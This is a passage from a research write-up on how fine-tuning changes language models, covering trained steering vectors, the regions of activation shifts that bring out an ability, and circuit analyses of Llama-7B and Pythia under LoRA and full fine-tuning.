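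Vectors trained on one model also improve related models. In three model families, vectors trained on the base model gave the Instruct version 55–94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors trained on the Instruct version gave the base model only 28–38% of the gain it got from its own. The lower figure could mean that an Instruct model's vectors rely partly on something that post-training added. They may also do less to fix the format of answers, which is mostly a problem for base models.

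### Different vectors for the same concept

The vector trained for a concept often points in a different direction from the one the model normally uses for that concept, though one might expect the two to match if training reuses the model's own representation. In an experiment from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Gemma learned the distances between "City 12345" and other cities, and could then answer questions about the real city behind the code name. Adding one trained vector wherever the code name appeared worked as well as LoRA. The researchers offer what they call a "fuzzy" hypothesis, that the model already represents the city, many circuits use this representation, and training finds a vector that activates it.

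An obvious candidate for such a vector is the difference between the activations for the real name and those for the code name. Adding that difference worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very little similarity to it, and little to one another across random seeds. The direction that a LoRA adapter added to a model trained to make cautious choices was easier to interpret. It was close to words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages.

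Gröger and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they extracted vectors from the base model's activations, for instance by comparing activations with and without the desired behaviour. Across the nine behaviours, the best extracted vectors scored 0.17, compared with 0.68 for trained vectors. For answering in French, the scores were 0.01 and 0.43.

A prompt and a trained vector may change activations differently at first but still use some of the same computation in later layers. The trained vectors were almost perpendicular to the average change that examples in the prompt caused, yet the resulting changes in late-layer activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Testing whether the two methods share computation would require disabling parts of the later layers and checking whether both fail together.

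### Why random guesses sometimes work

Gröger and colleagues use the same idea to explain why Gan and Isola could improve large models by adding random noise to their weights. On their account, many different shifts in a model's activations bring out the same ability. These shifts form a region, and a random change to the weights succeeds if the shift it causes falls within that region.

They measured the size of such regions by scaling and rotating trained vectors. A typical vector kept at least half its gain when scaled to between 0.61 and 1.86 times its original length, or when rotated by up to 50 degrees. They then searched for good random changes to the weights. The search never found one in the quarter of cases with the smallest regions, but succeeded 17% of the time in the quarter with the largest.

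The pattern fits the paper's account, but models also performed a behaviour better when its region was larger. The large regions and the successful guesses might therefore both occur because those behaviours are easy for the models.

On GSM8K, the activation changes from successful guesses had a median cosine similarity of only 0.23 with those from a trained shift adapter. New shift adapters trained on the answers of the successfully altered models captured 48% of the improvement, compared with 92% when they learned from a trained adapter's answers. A constant shift seems to account for about half of what the successful guesses achieved.

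### Old components and changed connections

The object-tracking circuit that survived fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* came from the original Llama-7B, which had to recall what was in one of seven boxes. Its 72 attention heads pass along the position of the right box in the text. The researchers then disabled all the other heads in versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic, which had also become better at this task:

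| Model | All heads | The original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Tuned with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 82% | 72% |

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* reports that the original circuit recovers 89% and 88% of the tuned models' performance. Like d90, these figures include what the model could already do before tuning. Of the 16-point improvement, the original heads account for seven points with LoRA (44% gap recovery) and six with full fine-tuning (38%). The tuned models' own circuits had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The original mechanism got stronger, but more than half of the gain needed additional heads. Those heads may do the same job as the original ones, which would still be reweighting, or they may do a different job. The similar results for LoRA and full fine-tuning are some of the better evidence for premise 2.

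Llama-7B could already do this task fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, instead chose arithmetic tasks on which the untuned models did badly. They estimated how much each connection between components mattered, kept the top 5% as the circuit, and repeated this throughout fine-tuning. Connections entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate of components. This held for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing connections.

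The counting method may exaggerate the contrast. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so a head could lose 19 of 20 connections and still count as unchanged. A connection also counts as new if it moves from just below the 5% cut-off before tuning to just above it afterwards, although it has only become stronger. The changes do seem to matter for performance. When the researchers gave extra LoRA rank to the five layers whose connections had changed most, accuracy on continuing number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they gave the same extra rank to five random layers.

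Wang and colleagues also tested small updates on the same tasks, which allows a rough comparison of update size with changes in circuits. They measured LoRA rank, not d90. A rank-two update to Pythia-1.4B trains about 0.11% as many parameters as the model has:

| Task | Untuned | Rank two | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting numbers up to 300 | 18.3% | 72.6% | 79.2% | 89% |
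| Multiplying and dividing | 39.8% | 90.0% | 95.8% | 90% |
| Continuing number sequences | 15.7% | 67.1% | 91.5% | 68% |
| Finding the least common multiple | 18.8% | 86.4% | 91.4% | 93% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 84.1% | 100.0% | 77% |

Low-rank updates recover most of the gain on tasks where fine-tuning also changes many of the important connections, so a small update doesn't imply that the connections stay the same. Update size may still be related to how much the circuits change, because IA3, which trains fewer parameters than LoRA, also changed them less.

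The most informative task combines two operations, as in (61 − 45) × 45. The untuned model solved 0.9% of these problems, and a rank-two update raised this to 59.6%. Of the 100 most important connections for the combined task, 69 were also in the top 100 of a circuit made by merging those for the separate operations. For comparison, the addition and multiplication circuits shared 51 of their top 100. This resembles the case of the model that had information about cities and currencies but could not connect them, where a small update creates a new ability mostly from existing components.

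Any new link would be among the other 31 connections. Disabling them in the untuned model would show whether they already did anything. Measuring d90 for the combined task and for each operation alone would then show how many extra dimensions are needed to join the operations.
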